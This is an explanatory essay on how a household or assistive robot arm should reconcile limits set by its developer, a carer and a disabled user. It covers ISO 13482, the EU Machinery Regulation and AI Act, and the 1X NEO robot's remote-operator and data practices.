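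When several people limit the same number, such as the temperature, the strictest limit applies. If the developer allows 70 °C, the carer 50 °C and the woman 65 °C, the arm serves coffee at up to 50 °C. If the carer withdraws his limit, the maximum rises to 65 °C. If the woman then raises hers to 80 °C, the maximum rises only to the developer's 70 °C. The order in which people set their limits makes no difference.

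Applying the strictest limit works for temperature, force and speed because everyone can agree which direction is stricter, but the position of the cup has no such direction. At 45 cm the gripper stays further from the woman's hand, but she has to lean further and may spill the coffee. A calculation cannot determine how much help she should get. The therapist's distance could be the default, and the woman could change it for one serving at a time.

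Tightening a limit at the wrong moment can also be dangerous. If the carer lowers the maximum temperature while the arm is holding a hot cup above the table, the arm may stop with the cup in the air. New limits should therefore take effect between servings, and there should be a separate stop control for emergencies.

### When the strictest limit overrides the person

In the simple version of this arrangement, the lowest limit always applies, so the carer's 50 °C overrides the woman's 65 °C, although she is the one who would be burned. Any relative with access to the settings can overrule her in the same way, which they could not do if she poured her own coffee. The rule therefore favours whoever is most cautious, even though it looks neutral, and a disabled person usually has a larger number of cautious people around her than others do.

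The developer can answer much of this objection by asking who bears the risk. If only the woman could be hurt, the maximum depends on her limit and the developer's:

$$T_{\max} = \min(T_{\text{developer}},\ T_{\text{woman}}) = \min(70,\ 65) = 65\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The robot can still show her the carer's recommendation. If the drink could scald someone else, such as the grandchild who runs through the kitchen, the limits set by the people responsible for the child also apply, and the maximum drops to 50 °C. The robot would need to detect the child reliably, which a camera facing the table may not do. Until it can, the household could switch to the lower limit by hand whenever the child visits.

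The carer has interests of his own, since he would have to treat any burn and might have to explain it to his employer. These are good reasons to tell him what she has chosen, but weaker reasons to let him veto what she drinks.

The remaining limit is the developer's 70 °C, which the company set without knowing her. A company has more to lose from a loose limit that injures someone than from a tight one that makes the robot less useful to a few customers, so its limits will tend to be too tight. A limit that reflects what the machine cannot do reliably, such as stop within 5 cm, is easier to justify than a temperature limit meant to protect her from her own choice. The developer could at least publish the reason for each limit and offer a way to raise some of them, for example after she and an occupational therapist have tested the arm with a lidded cup.

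When a user cannot weigh a particular risk, for instance because of advanced dementia, someone else has to make that decision. The decision-maker need not take over every setting. A user who cannot judge whether a drink is too hot may still know that she does not want the robot's arm near her face.

Protections for the user's limits do not help if only the carer has an account. The carer will often set up the robot, and the limits recorded as the user's will then be whatever the carer enters. Users need their own way to see, add and remove limits, in a form they can use without the carer.

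### How much control disabled people want

There is little direct evidence about whose limits prevail. *Emerging technologies for assistive robotics* (Alboul, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2023) summarises workshops in which people with various physical impairments imagined a useful robot. The workshops produced 31 themes. Help with physical tasks scored highest, at 16. Monitoring the user, help with sensory difficulties and voice activation scored 7 each, relief from the burden of management 6, and creating the robot with users 5.

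These scores show which topics mattered to the participants, but they do not measure how much control the participants wanted. A person who wants to activate a robot by voice may want to start every action herself, or may find buttons difficult. But the score for relief from management is evidence against any arrangement that requires a person to approve dozens of actions a day. The participants also valued monitoring, which Alboul and colleagues suggest may be unexpected given current concerns about privacy.

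Wilson describes the design of a robot that guides blind people through buildings. The design team included people with visual impairments. They rejected a robot that would approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, because they wanted to decide for themselves whether and when to get help. This is one team's decision about one robot, and a person who cannot easily call for help might decide differently.

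Both sources are consistent with a robot that waits for the user to start a task and then carries it out with few questions. Limits that the user sets once suit such a robot better than a veto over each action. Researchers have not yet tested that preference by letting disabled people live with both arrangements, and Wilson acknowledges that the field still needs ways to measure a robot's effect on its user's autonomy.

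### What the ISO standard leaves to the manufacturer

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots like the coffee arm. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), makes the manufacturer and the supplier responsible for meeting its requirements. It excludes medical devices, so a robot sold for therapy may need to follow other rules even if it makes the same movements as one sold for household help. In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval.

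An earlier draft of that edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits, so a touch on the shoulder can be allowed even if the woman has forbidden it. The draft also has a category for wearable robots that the user can overpower, but a healthy tester may be able to overpower a device that she cannot.

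The standard does not supply the 30 newtons in the kitchen example either. The 2014 edition notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for impacts such as collisions. The 2024 draft defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, and warns that figures in some standards it cites may not suit elderly people and children. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the update provides no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of people and robots working together. In that article, technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that this is a problem. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own force limit through a risk assessment.

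The 2014 edition covers property and domestic animals where appropriate, whereas the 2024 draft is limited primarily to human safety, so the woman's laptop may be less protected than before. A rule against carrying coffee over it would then depend on the household and on whatever settings the manufacturer offers.

The draft has new clauses on cybersecurity, including one on managing access privileges, and a clause on robots with several command devices. Both matter in a home where the woman and her carer each have a controller. Controlling access determines who can give the robot orders, but not what it should do when two authorised people disagree.

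### When teaching changes a robot after its sale

ISO standards are voluntary, but companies can use some of them to show that they comply with EU law. The European Commission requested the new edition of ISO 13482, and the 2024 draft has an annex that relates it to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

The EU Machinery Regulation contains rules for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the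 manufacturer must ensure that these data are kept for a year.

These requirements closely resemble the layered arrangement. The carer may teach the arm a new route around the fruit bowl, but his demonstrations must not raise the force cap. The woman may ask for more distance from her hand, unless this creates a new hazard, such as the cup stopping above her lap.

Responsibility for a modified robot depends largely on whether the manufacturer foresaw the change. The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Teaching a robot through its own interface would rarely qualify, because the manufacturer sold the robot for that purpose and should have assessed that use. A clinic that bypassed the force cap for its patients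 could take on the manufacturer's duties, but a private person who did so on her own robot for her own use would not.

The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that keep evolving and perform safety functions. A filter that learns from the woman how close the cup may come could fall under this rule if it is her only protection from a collision. If it only adds distance to a fixed collision filter, the company can more easily argue that it is a comfort setting. Developers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the learned comfort boundary separate from the fixed collision boundary.

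It is less clear whether every home robot counts as machinery. The Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), dated January, is a draft of a separate standard for household robots. A company that sells the same robot arm for both chores and personal care may have to work out which set of rules applies.

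The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain product laws. If such a system keeps learning after it is sold, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the first one. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For robot arms sold in early 2027, the machinery rules will therefore apply before the high-risk duties do.

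None of these rules determines whether the woman's limit or her carer's prevails. They leave the manufacturer to judge whether coffee at 65 °C is a hazardous situation or an ordinary drink. Because the manufacturer cannot inspect what each household will teach the robot, it can assess only the bounds within which the teaching takes place.

### A home robot with a remote operator

In late October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, 1X planned to deliver it by December 2026.

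1X's product page, *NEO*, describes a "Scheduled Expert Mode" for complex tasks that the robot does not know. An employee supervises the robot remotely at scheduled times to finish the task and help the robot learn. Owners can also steer it with a phone and a virtual-reality headset.

The operator does more than supervise the robot. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first. In an early press trial described in SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a person controlled every movement. Even so, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. OODA Loop notes that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

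The company has fixed some limits itself. Børnich says in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* that the robot cannot pick up anything too heavy, hot or sharp, and SMARTmania reports that cooking will be blocked at first. The woman could therefore not get coffee from NEO as hot as she liked. This is a reasonable precaution for a new robot whose hands, according to 1X, can move at up to 8 metres a second. The company also advertises NEO's soft body and low score on a measure of head injury, but these don't prevent scalds.

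SMARTmania reports that the robot's owner must schedule each remote session and then admit the operator by voice or phone. The lights on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is in control, so others in the room can tell, provided they can see the lights and know what they mean. But the owner may not be the person who needs protecting. If a woman's son bought the robot, he could admit a stranger while she is getting dressed. In a shared home, everyone the cameras might show should be able to refuse a session.

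Owners can also close off rooms, but reports differ on what this does. SMARTmania describes rooms that the robot never enters, so it will not clean a forbidden bathroom even when working on its own. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes rooms that the robot may not enter under remote control. The first limit protects privacy but rules out the robot's help in that room, while the second could still let the robot work there with its cameras on. A disabled person who needs help in the bathroom would need to know which limit applies before relying on the robot.

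The company also promises to blur people in the operator's view. This protects their privacy but may hide what the operator needs to see, such as exactly where a person's fingers are when the robot hands them a cup. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich acknowledges a constant risk of security breaches, and an intruder who took over the controls could move the robot's arms as well as watch through its cameras.

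SMARTmania reports that every expert session helps improve the model that runs on all NEO robots. In learning-from-demonstration terms, the operator is a teacher who demonstrates by teleoperation, so his habits can shape how robots behave in homes he has never seen. If he steers around a woman's laptop because she has asked him to, those robots may learn the detour but not her rule, as with any demonstration.

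1X tells customers that sharing data is optional and that it will not sell the data or build profiles from it, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Yet SMARTmania reports that Børnich describes data sharing as part of a social contract with the first buyers, and Road to VR quotes him as presenting privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data its owner gives up. That choice is hardest for someone who depends on the robot. If opting out meant that the robot could not fold laundry, a user who cannot fold it herself would have to find someone else to do it.

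Opting out later also does not remove what a model has learned from earlier recordings. The household should therefore get separate settings for admitting an operator, storing the recording and using it for training, with storage and training off until the people in the recording agree. The woman could then accept an operator's help with the laundry without letting the company train other people's robots on a video of her home.
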